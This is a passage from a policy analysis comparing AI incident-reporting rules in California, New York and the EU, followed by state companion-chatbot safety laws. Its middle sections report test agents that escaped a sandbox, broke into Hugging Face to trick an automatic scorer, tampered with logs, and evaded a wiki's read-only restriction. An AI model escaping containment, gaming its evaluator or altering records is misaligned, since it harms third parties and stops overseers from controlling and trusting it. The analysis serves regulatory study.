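Under the part of California's SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. This notice need not go to Cal OES, so a cautious developer would call the police first and still file the ordinary report. The law also encourages developers to voluntarily report incidents involving foundation models below the compute threshold.

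New York requires reports to the new office within DFS within 72 hours, and also has the 24-hour rule for imminent danger. In Illinois, reports will go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The deadline there may differ even though the definition is identical, so developers will need to check the Illinois act.

### When does the clock start?

California requires developers to report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. New York requires a report within 72 hours of the developer determining that an incident occurred, according to Governor Hochul's office when it announced the act in December 2025. New York's deadline therefore expires later than California's if the determination comes more than 12 days after discovery.

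This example assumes for the moment that the deleted log entry qualifies as a critical safety incident. Our company notices gaps in its logs on 1 March and confirms on 9 March that the model made them. Its safety committee concludes on 30 March that the incident meets the legal definition. California could reasonably treat 9 March as the date of discovery, which makes the report due on 24 March. If New York counts from the committee's conclusion, its report is due on 2 April, nine days after California's. The company could argue in California too that it discovered a "critical safety incident" only when it knew that the behaviour met the definition. If California accepted that argument, companies could gain more time to report in both states by having their committees decide later. DFS can address this through its rulemaking power, for instance by counting from the day a reasonable developer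 would have reached a conclusion.

The EU's reporting periods start earlier. Under Article 73, they run from awareness of the incident, and after a death the provider must report as soon as it suspects that its system was the cause. The outer limits run from when the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware, which leaves unclear whether a deployer's awareness starts the provider's deadline. Suppose a patient dies on 1 March, and the hospital realises the same day that an AI system was involved but tells the provider only on 8 March. The provider's ten-day limit ends on 11 March if the hospital's awareness counts, but on 18 March if only the provider's does. "Where applicable" may refer only to cases where the deployer makes the report itself, which the Act requires if it cannot reach the provider. Until the Commission settles the point, providers can protect themselves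 with contracts that require customers to notify them within a day.

Under the Code, reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A model provider is often several companies away from the victim and may learn of an incident from a newspaper. The Code therefore suggests that signatories watch media reports and incident databases, and make it easy for customers and outsiders to report problems. A company that does this well will face more deadlines than one that never looks, which is one reason the Code has to include a duty to look.

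### What a report must contain

California requires little detail in an incident report. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was connected with internal use of the model. A developer that learns more may file an amended report but does not have to. A developer could, for example, meet the requirement with a page stating that its model had deleted log entries to hide that it had copied a password. The developer would not have to explain how the model got the password, how long this went unnoticed, or what the developer has changed since. New York's reports may become more useful if DFS uses its power to ask for more information.

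The Commission's template for general-purpose models asks for much more. As far as the provider knows, its first report must cover:

- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- the model involved;
- the evidence of the model's involvement;
- what the provider has done or plans to do in response;
- what it recommends that the AI Office or national authorities do.

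By the final report, the provider must add a root cause analysis, including the inputs, the outputs and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. It must also describe patterns from its monitoring that may be connected with the incident, such as earlier near misses. Near misses alone do not trigger a report under the Code, so the AI Office is most likely to learn of them from these descriptions. If our company had blocked 40 similar attempts in the month before a successful attack, those attempts would show that it had some warning.

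A provider that lacks some of this information at first must record that it is missing. The level of detail should match the severity of the incident. A provider may group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. Because the AI Office may receive many versions of the same report, act legal would have expected the template to have a clear field for marking each one as initial, intermediate or final. The separate template for high-risk systems accompanied the Commission's draft guidance and may still change with it.

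The Commission says that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is cautious about whether this will hold in practice. An injured person's lawyer would want to read a detailed root-cause analysis, and the Commission's statement does not bind a national court hearing a damages claim. Companies therefore have reason to be careful, perhaps overly so, when writing reports.

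### Who may read the reports?

None of these reports is meant for the public. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law. The attorney general or Cal OES may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. Because sharing is optional, a report about a model that helps with cyberattacks could stay within Cal OES.

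From 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report containing only anonymised and combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. Few companies train frontier models, which limits how much detail the report can include. If two companies each report an incident in a year, almost any specific detail could reveal which company was involved, but without such details readers would learn only that there were two incidents.

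Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents confidentially through Cal OES's portal. The office must review developers' reports, but reviewing the public's reports is optional. Public reports could still matter for the incident categories that depend on injury, since a victim or hospital may know about the harm long before the developer does.

In the EU, Article 78 requires authorities to protect confidential information and trade secrets, and Article 73 does not require them to publish incident reports. National authorities still pass the information to the Commission, and the AI Office passes what it receives about high-risk systems to the authority in the provider's home country. Arnold and Llerena note that the Act also allows sharing with countries outside the EU that have signed confidentiality agreements, so an American agency might learn about an incident at an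 American company from EU officials. Neither Article 73 nor SB 53 requires the company to tell the people who were harmed.

### Other reports about the same event

An AI incident can also trigger reports under cybersecurity and data-protection law. The EU's NIS 2 cybersecurity directive requires hospitals, cloud companies and many other important services to send an early warning within 24 hours of a significant incident and a fuller notice within 72 hours. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an organisation to tell the data-protection authority about a breach of personal data within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. American states have their own laws on notifying people whose data leaks. The Commission has proposed a single online entry point, run by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, so that one submission can count towards several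 EU duties, as the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) explains. The data strand of the Commission's wider simplification package was still pending in July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. Until such an entry point exists, a company has to keep track of where and when to file each report.

### Two invented incidents

Both events take place in March 2028, when all the rules discussed here should apply to newly sold Annex III systems and to frontier models. They involve our company's successor model, which exceeds both compute thresholds.

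In the first, an intruder copies the model's weights from the company's servers. The company notices two days later. As far as anyone knows, nobody has used the copy to cause harm.

In the second, a vendor has used the model to build a tool that classifies emergency calls and dispatches a French hospital's ambulances, a high-risk use under Annex III. The tool, which can issue commands on the hospital's network, floods the patient-records system with requests and brings it down for nine hours. Doctors cannot look up allergies, and a patient dies after receiving the wrong drug.

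| Regime | Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Hospital outage, one death |
|---|---|---|
| Article 73 | No report: no high-risk system has caused a listed harm | The vendor reports to the French authority within 10 days, or 2 if the disruption was irreversible |
| Article 55, if the company signed the Code | The company reports to the AI Office within 5 days | The company reports to the AI Office within 10 days, or 2 if the disruption was irreversible |
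| Article 55, if it did not sign | Arguably no report until a listed harm occurs | Report to the AI Office without undue delay |
| California SB 53 | No report unless death or bodily injury results | Report to Cal OES within 15 days, but only if this was a loss of control |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Report to the DFS office within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Report to the state's emergency agency by the act's deadline, on the same condition |

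The theft is arguably the more dangerous event, because the company cannot recall the stolen copy. Yet only the EU requires a report, and the clear five-day deadline depends on a voluntary code. The company may choose to warn the American authorities, and other laws might require it to do so if the intruder also took customers' data. The states would also require a report if the model had helped the intruder by deceiving the company's monitoring, because the fourth category does not require an injury.

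The vendor cannot be sure whether it has two days or ten to report the hospital incident. The records system came back, which suggests that the disruption was reversible, but the hospital cannot go back and provide the care that patients missed during those nine hours. Since Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, the vendor loses little by filing within two days. The hospital must itself inform the vendor immediately. Our company's deadline under the Code runs from when it learns that its model was involved, so a vendor that withholds this to protect its reputation can delay the report to the AI Office by weeks.

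Whether the states require a report depends almost entirely on what "loss of control" means, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophe and the model neither leaked nor deceived its developer. If the tool only repeated a faulty command, the company could argue that this was an ordinary software failure and file no report in any of the three states. If the hospital's administrator had revoked the tool's access and the model had found another way into the network, the case for a report would be much stronger.

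## Did the rules catch the incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share. By then, SB 53 had been in force for six months, and the EU's duties for the most capable models had been in force for almost a year. The break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so it was the kind of early warning that incident reporting is supposed to bring to governments' attention.

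### What happened at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit software flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment without direct internet access, according to its 21 July account (OpenAI, 2026). The models found a previously unknown flaw, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems. An internal research prototype led the effort, and a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July, according to the California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing.

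Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what followed. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly on 21 July. It later conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

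OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research group, to examine the agents' behavior. According to METR (2026), two METR employees and a Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board and that 700 of them joined the attack. They concluded that the agents could already produce answers to the test and were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. This differed from OpenAI's account in July, which said the models were after the solutions.

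The investigators agreed to exclude a good deal from their investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs as out of scope. It also excludes events before 7 July and after 13 July, including a continuing compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to Redwood Research, the investigators could describe the terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact other non-public information. A regulator would probably have started by asking whether the precautions were adequate and what OpenAI's staff knew before July, both of which were excluded.

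### Applying the state definition

California's was the only one of the three state laws in force. Soon after the incident, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI applied the definition that all three laws share. Since nobody was hurt, only the deception category could apply, and it requires all of its elements to be present.

**Deceptive techniques against the developer.** In July the public did not know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Evidence published in August shows that agents tried to disguise their cheating, partly by tampering with records of their own actions, but Greenblatt reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". They mostly aimed to fool the scoring program. SB 53 does not settle whether deceiving a program OpenAI relied on amounts to deceiving OpenAI. The state could argue that it does, and OpenAI could answer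 that cheating a scoring program falls short of that.

The statute covers subverting controls or monitoring only when it is done by deception. The agents got past OpenAI's controls, but breaking out through a software flaw is not obviously deceptive. Tampering with records fits the statute's wording better than the escape does.

SB 53 has an exclusion for "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior." KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the text better because "this behavior" refers to deception, whereas OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking.

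Arnold and Llerena consider materially increased catastrophic risk the hardest element to satisfy, because an intrusion without injuries and with limited financial harm falls far short of mass casualties. But the definition of catastrophic risk lists both carrying out a cyberattack without human oversight and evading the developer's control, and the agents did both. They did not cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Two competent officials could easily disagree about whether the agents' success makes such harm materially more likely, because that is a prediction.

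Cal OES decided that the law did not apply. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A spokesperson later said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is a good reason not to require a report whenever a criminal steals an employee's password, but it is much less persuasive when the company's own models are the attackers. Cal OES took its position 16 days before METR and Redwood published their evidence of tampering. The Assembly staff's paper for the same hearing summarised the reporting duty as covering deaths, injuries and damage above a billion dollars, but omitted deception, the one category that might have applied.

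A report under SB 53 would have given the state little information. If OpenAI discovered a critical safety incident on 20 July, its report was due on 4 August and could have been a few sentences long. OpenAI's public post of 21 July already contained more than the law would have required.

### What the EU did with its notification

OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief published by the research organisation GovAI on 18 September. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them about their incidents before the public knew, The Indian Express reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI found its evidence on 20 July and went public on 21 July, so it must have briefed the Commission within about a day. If that briefing counts as a report, it would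 be well within the Code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches.

The Commission followed up more slowly. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information at the end of August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. On 6 November the office asked both companies more specific questions: how many incidents there had been, which of them took place in Europe and which models were involved.

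ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation for the second round of questions. She said the companies had filed reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She added that it had learned of some cases from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. When the office sent these questions, it had found no breach and imposed no penalty.

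It may also face a legal challenge if it tries. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these events (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepted that the rules do not apply during testing, but argued that they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

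The research prototype makes that argument difficult. OpenAI says it never intended to release the prototype, and Greenblatt estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. If the Act covers only models on the market, the Commission may have to base its case on that small part of the attack. The official's reading avoids this problem and makes practical sense, since an escaped prototype can do outsiders as much harm as a product. Oddly, though, it means that a developer's legal duty to contain a model under test would begin only after containment had failed. Unlike a company that refused to sign the Code, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it awkward to argue that their tests were outside the AI Office's authority, because the Code they signed also covers development and internal use.

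### The disclosures that followed

OpenAI's announcement led other developers to review their own tests. Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, and disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations after a misconfigured test environment let them reach the internet. Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. By October, Virkkunen also listed Google DeepMind among the developers that had lost control of agents. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover the Anthropic and Meta incidents. In the EU, any duty to report depends on how the dispute about testing is resolved. If the Commission is right, Anthropic and Google had to meet the Code's deadlines because they signed it. Meta did not sign, so it only had to report "without undue delay", and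 it could argue that it had no duty to report at all unless the incident led to one of the harms listed in the Act.

The German wiki case is more troubling because it came first. In May, thousands of OpenAI agents had permission to read a website built by German software developers, but not to post on it. They got around the restriction and left about 18,000 messages, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Reuters made this public in September. OpenAI has filed an incident report with the Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. If OpenAI filed in the spring, the EU had a warning before the Hugging Face attack and apparently did not act on it in time. If it filed in September, it reported the incident only after the news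 broke.

According to PYMNTS, OpenAI responded that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour in training, evaluation or deployment. This is a fair description of California, where the law does not cover most such behaviour. It is less accurate for the EU, which requires reports of serious incidents, though it is not yet settled how far that duty extends to models under development.

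### Would near-miss reports have helped?

The first of GovAI's seven recommendations is mandatory reporting of near misses, and the Hugging Face incident strongly supports it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting flaws and leaving their test environments. According to Mission Local, OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A duty to report that activity could have given Cal OES up to two months' notice.

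But a company can report only what it notices. OpenAI understood some of the signs only in hindsight, and a reporting duty would not have changed that. A near-miss reporting rule therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor, or it will reward companies for not looking for problems.

The number of reports is the main practical objection. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* cites an estimate that near misses are about 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held for AI, the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents would correspond to:

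4 × 300 = 1,200 near misses

The ratio does not come from AI laboratories, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Still, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding only 38 people to monitor all AI companies just before its powers began. Cal OES also handles fires and earthquakes. An office that reads 50 of the 1,200 reports it receives may miss the one that mattered, and the company that filed it can then say it told the state.

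Arnold and Llerena suggest that companies could reduce the reporting burden by sending periodic summaries of less serious events, and by sending only a simple notice at first when a quick report would interfere with containment. A quarterly list might have been enough in this case, because a reader who saw agents leaving their environments in May and again in June would have had reason to ask about July's tests.

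### Training, internal use and OpenAI's own proposal

GovAI's second recommendation is to cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. In the EU, this would end the argument over whether the Act applies to escaped test models. In California, it would have made less difference, because SB 53's incident rules already cover unreleased models. The obstacle there was that the rules require injury, or deception together with catastrophic risk. Adding the words "including during training" without changing those conditions would not have made the attack clearly reportable.

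On 21 August, OpenAI asked for its own change to SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company wants the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI defined these incidents as conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

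This definition is far easier to apply than the current one, because nobody has to decide what a model intended or how likely a catastrophe has become. It covers the Hugging Face attack and probably Anthropic's three incidents. It probably doesn't cover the German wiki incident, where the agents evaded a restriction but apparently took nothing confidential, and it doesn't cover agents that break through OpenAI's own internal barriers without threatening anyone else. Such breaches were among the warning signs before July, so OpenAI's proposal would have required a report on the attack but perhaps not on the events that led to it.

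Arnold and Llerena would go much further and require reporting of information that is unexpected, indicates advanced capabilities in fields such as biology or cyber offence, or reveals a safety or security failure. This would have covered everything described here, but it would be hard to comply with, since a compliance officer cannot easily tell what a government would find unexpected, and every new model does something unexpected. They propose giving an agency power to refine the categories by regulation, as New York has partly done. A workable first rule might list events, such as a model leaving its test environment or using credentials nobody gave it, and let the agency drop those that turn out to be trivial.

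Some people suspect OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect established companies from smaller rivals, though he acknowledged that the safeguards might be necessary anyway (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made the same point about costs to Governor Newsom a year earlier, when it was arguing for fewer state rules. The objection is a reason to be careful about who must build expensive monitoring, but it has little force against requiring a short report on an attack that has already happened.

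OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session, and SB 53 had apparently not been amended by early December. Newsom's November recommendations go beyond what OpenAI asked for, but they are not law.

### Investigations, evidence and attribution

GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Outsiders investigated the July attack only because OpenAI chose to let them, and OpenAI agreed the investigation's limits. Even so, the investigators replaced the company's first explanation of the agents' motive with a better-supported one. The motive matters for prevention because hiding a test's answers more carefully would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but hardly discussed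 OpenAI's organisational failures. A compulsory investigation could cover those failures if the law set its scope.

The EU rules have the same gap. A company's incident reports must eventually include a root cause analysis, but the company writes it. GovAI notes that the rules don't require an independent investigation or the routine sharing of lessons with other developers.

According to The Decoder, METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major developers. Fully investigating all of them would occupy every qualified team for a long time, so the threshold for investigating an incident needs to be well above the threshold for reporting one.

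The proposal to specify which data developers must preserve would have made less difference this time, because OpenAI still had detailed records and handed over many of them. But the agents had tried to alter some logs, so a preservation rule should require at least one copy that the models cannot access. The rule should also apply from the start of each test, since nobody knows in advance which test will go wrong.

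More reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it, which GovAI calls for, would have had a more immediate effect. Hugging Face spent several days fighting an attacker it could not identify, while OpenAI had the means to switch the models off. If the agents' traffic had carried a reliable sign of its origin, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI during the attack. But models that can tamper with records might also remove such a sign, so developers would have to attach it somewhere outside the models' control.

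### Should candid companies get protection?

Reporting an incident also exposes a company to investigation. After OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general opened an investigation and members of Congress demanded records. A developer that had a similar incident but didn't disclose it faced neither. Arnold and Llerena warn that voluntary disclosure brings more scrutiny to companies that offer information than to those that don't. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* likewise suggests shielding developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and stresses that the agency receiving the reports needs resources.

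The Hugging Face attack is a weak argument for such protection, because the victim had already gone public and OpenAI would have had trouble staying silent for long. The wiki case is a better argument, because no victim forced disclosure in May, and an offer of protection might have brought the matter to an American regulator months earlier.

The protection would have to be narrow. It should stop prosecutors and claimants from using the report as evidence but leave them free to prove the same facts from other sources. It should also lapse if the company files late or leaves out what it knows. If a report instead made a company immune from claims over the incident itself, Hugging Face could lose its right to compensation because OpenAI had filed a report. Even with the narrower protection, lawyers would argue for years about which evidence came from the report.

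### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that he believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack. The bill's wording makes this plausible, but not certain. SB 1047 defined a reportable incident as one that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm in one of several ways, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request and a critical failure of the developer's controls. It did not require proof of deception or injury. But OpenAI could still have argued, much as it could under SB 53, that a break-in at one software company did not demonstrably increase the risk of mass casualties or comparable damage.

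A report under SB 1047 would also have added little in July. The bill allowed 72 hours, so OpenAI would have had until 23 July to give the attorney general the information it made public on 21 July. The bill might have mattered more in May, if OpenAI had recognised its agents' behaviour as a failure of its controls.

SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but that would not have stopped this attack, because OpenAI did not know that its agents were carrying it out. The bill's annual outside audits were more likely to have helped. An auditor who visited in June could have asked about the irregular activity and how the company was containing its tests, although one who visited in March would have found nothing yet. Newsom's office replies that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". A former OpenAI employee estimates that the veto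 of SB 1047 set state AI policy back roughly two years. If that is right, without the veto California would by now have been revising its reporting threshold based on earlier cases. Instead, Cal OES had to apply a new, untested threshold to the first major attack.

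## What must consumer chatbots do to protect their users?

When a chatbot encourages one teenager to harm himself, the harm falls far below the frontier laws' threshold for catastrophic risk. Such harm tends to build up over weeks of private conversation, often on a service whose operator did not train the model. States therefore wrote separate laws for whoever offers the chatbot to the public.

Lawsuits by bereaved parents did much to prompt these duties. A Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, after her son died by suicide. She described his relationship with a chatbot as emotionally and sexually abusive, according to The Independent's *California governor signs law to protect kids from the risks of AI*. Character.AI and Google settled several such suits in January 2026, including one over a 14-year-old in Florida, AlgeriaTech (2026) reports.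 The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in 2025, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, which he used. OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court response, and the parents' claims were still allegations when the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) described them in September. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer-protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*.

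### California's SB 243, duty by duty

California's SB 243, enacted as *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several conversations and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". It excludes customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Rest of the West* (2026) warns that tutoring tools and general-purpose chatbots could be covered, because the definition depends on what a chatbot can do, not what its maker intends. A homework helper that remembers a pupil and chats about her day probably counts as a companion chatbot in California, however it is advertised.

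The duties fall on the operator, meaning whoever makes the service available to users in the state.

If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must clearly tell users that it is artificial. Operators must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

**Crisis protocol.** Under SB 243, an operator may let its chatbot talk to users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include sending users who express suicidal thoughts a message that refers them to a crisis service, such as a hotline. The law specifies no other response to these users, so operators decide whether the chatbot should then continue the conversation, change its tone or stop. Operators must publish details of the protocol on their websites.

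**Known minors.** If the operator knows that a user is under 18, it must tell the user that they are interacting with AI and repeat this at least every three hours, with a reminder to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. That wording may not cover suggestive written role-play. Because these duties depend on actual knowledge, operators have a reason not to ask users their age.

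**Annual reports.** From 1 July 2027, operators must tell California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. The office will publish data from the reports. If one service reports 40,000 referrals and another of the same size reports 2,000, the first may have more users in distress or a filter that reacts to every mention of death, or the second may be missing most of the people it should catch. Readers could tell these explanations apart if they knew how many alarms were false, but SB 243 limits the reports to the information it lists. It requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but not to report the measurements.

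**Right to sue.** Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. For example, a teenager who never got a three-hour reminder has to show that its absence injured him.

### Adam's Law and a six-month gap

On 10 September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI publicly supported the law, which replaces SB 243's duties towards known minors with duties much closer to safety by design. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator must assess the risks to children before it releases a new or substantially modified chatbot, and take measures that reasonably reduce those risks.

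An operator that lets children use its chatbot must by default switch off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, and limit use to one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The operator must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest, claiming to have feelings, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

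The crisis duty is also more specific. If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent through a linked account or give the child a streamlined way to connect to a helpline. It can always choose the helpline, so parents may not learn of the danger before their child is harmed. If the operator learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. It does not have to report the death to the state, whereas a frontier developer would have to report a death caused by a loss of control. The attorney general must open a complaints channel by 2028, so officials may depend on families to report these cases.

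National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026) notes that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 but that most of its requirements start on 1 July. The clause deleting SB 243's duties towards known minors has no delayed date. California therefore appears to have left a six-month gap in which operators owe known minors neither the old three-hour reminders nor the new protections. The crisis protocol and the general notice still apply during the gap. The duty to determine users' ages also has no delayed date, so operators may have to identify which users are children from January, although most of the duties to protect them start in July.

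The first independent audits are due by January 2029, and until 2032 only operators with revenue of at least $500 million need them. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. Children can sue over actual harm, but they can't claim SB 243's $1,000 minimum in damages, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the industry group TechNet objected to the overlap with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network objected to the cost for start-ups. The temporary audit exemption partly addresses the concern about cost, though small companies must still do the risk assessment.

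### New York bans features

The first of New York's two laws, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect on 5 November 2025, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. It applies to systems that remember users, ask unprompted questions about their emotions and sustain a personal dialogue. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, and must tell every user at the start and every three hours that they are not talking to a human. AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025) shows that only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day that go into a suicide-prevention fund.

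Governor Hochul signed the second law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers almost any generative chatbot that holds an ongoing conversation, with narrow exceptions for uses such as customer service. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including claiming to be human, claiming a personal relationship, offering personal opinions, flattering the user, encouraging secrecy, and producing sexually explicit output. Operators may provide these features only after an approved age check shows that the user is not a minor. In practice, operators must therefore either check everyone's age or switch the features off for everyone.

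Critics reasonably object that the wording is unclear. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". If a 16-year-old asks a chatbot whether her essay is any good, the reply "I think the opening is strong" might be a personal opinion, flattery or useful teaching. The Business Council's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a New York employers' group's memo against an earlier version, argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from useful tools. The attorney general can clarify some of the wording by regulation.

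One of the twelve features could undermine the law's purpose. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about her health or well-being more than 12 hours earlier, or in any previous session. If she writes on Monday evening that she wants to die and returns on Tuesday afternoon asking how to be alone for the weekend, the chatbot needs Monday's conversation to detect the danger. Adam's Law exempts information needed for the child's safety from its memory limit. Operators could argue that New York's Article 47 still requires them to detect suicidal thoughts, since Article 48 does not override it, but an explicit exception would be safer.

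### Twelve states, several versions

Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect, and the other nine take effect in 2027. The table compares the most detailed laws.

| Law and start | Design duty | Crisis duty | Reporting | Remedy |
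|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243, January 2026 | Notice that the chatbot is artificial; reminders and sexual-content limits for known minors, until the end of 2026 | Published protocol with referral to crisis services | Yearly referral counts to the state from July 2027 | Injured users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
| California Adam's Law, mostly July 2027 | Child risk assessment; limits on time, memory and simulated romance | Referral; in imminent danger, notice to a parent or direct access to a helpline | Public safety policy; audit summary to the attorney general | Penalties per affected child; harmed children can sue |
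| New York Article 47, November 2025 | Notice at the start and every three hours | Detection and referral | No regular report | Attorney general: up to $15,000 a day |
| New York Article 48, January 2027 | Twelve features off unless an age check shows the user is not a minor | No output that promotes or facilitates self-harm | No regular report | Attorney general: up to $25,000 per violation |
| Oregon SB 1546, January 2027 | Reminders for minors every three hours; no simulated emotional dependence | Referral, then "additional intervention" if distress continues | Annual public report | Users can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation |
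| Washington HB 2225, January 2027 | Reminders every hour for minors and every three hours for adults; no manipulative engagement techniques with minors | Referral; protocol also covers eating disorders | Published protocol | Users can sue; extra damages capped at $25,000 |

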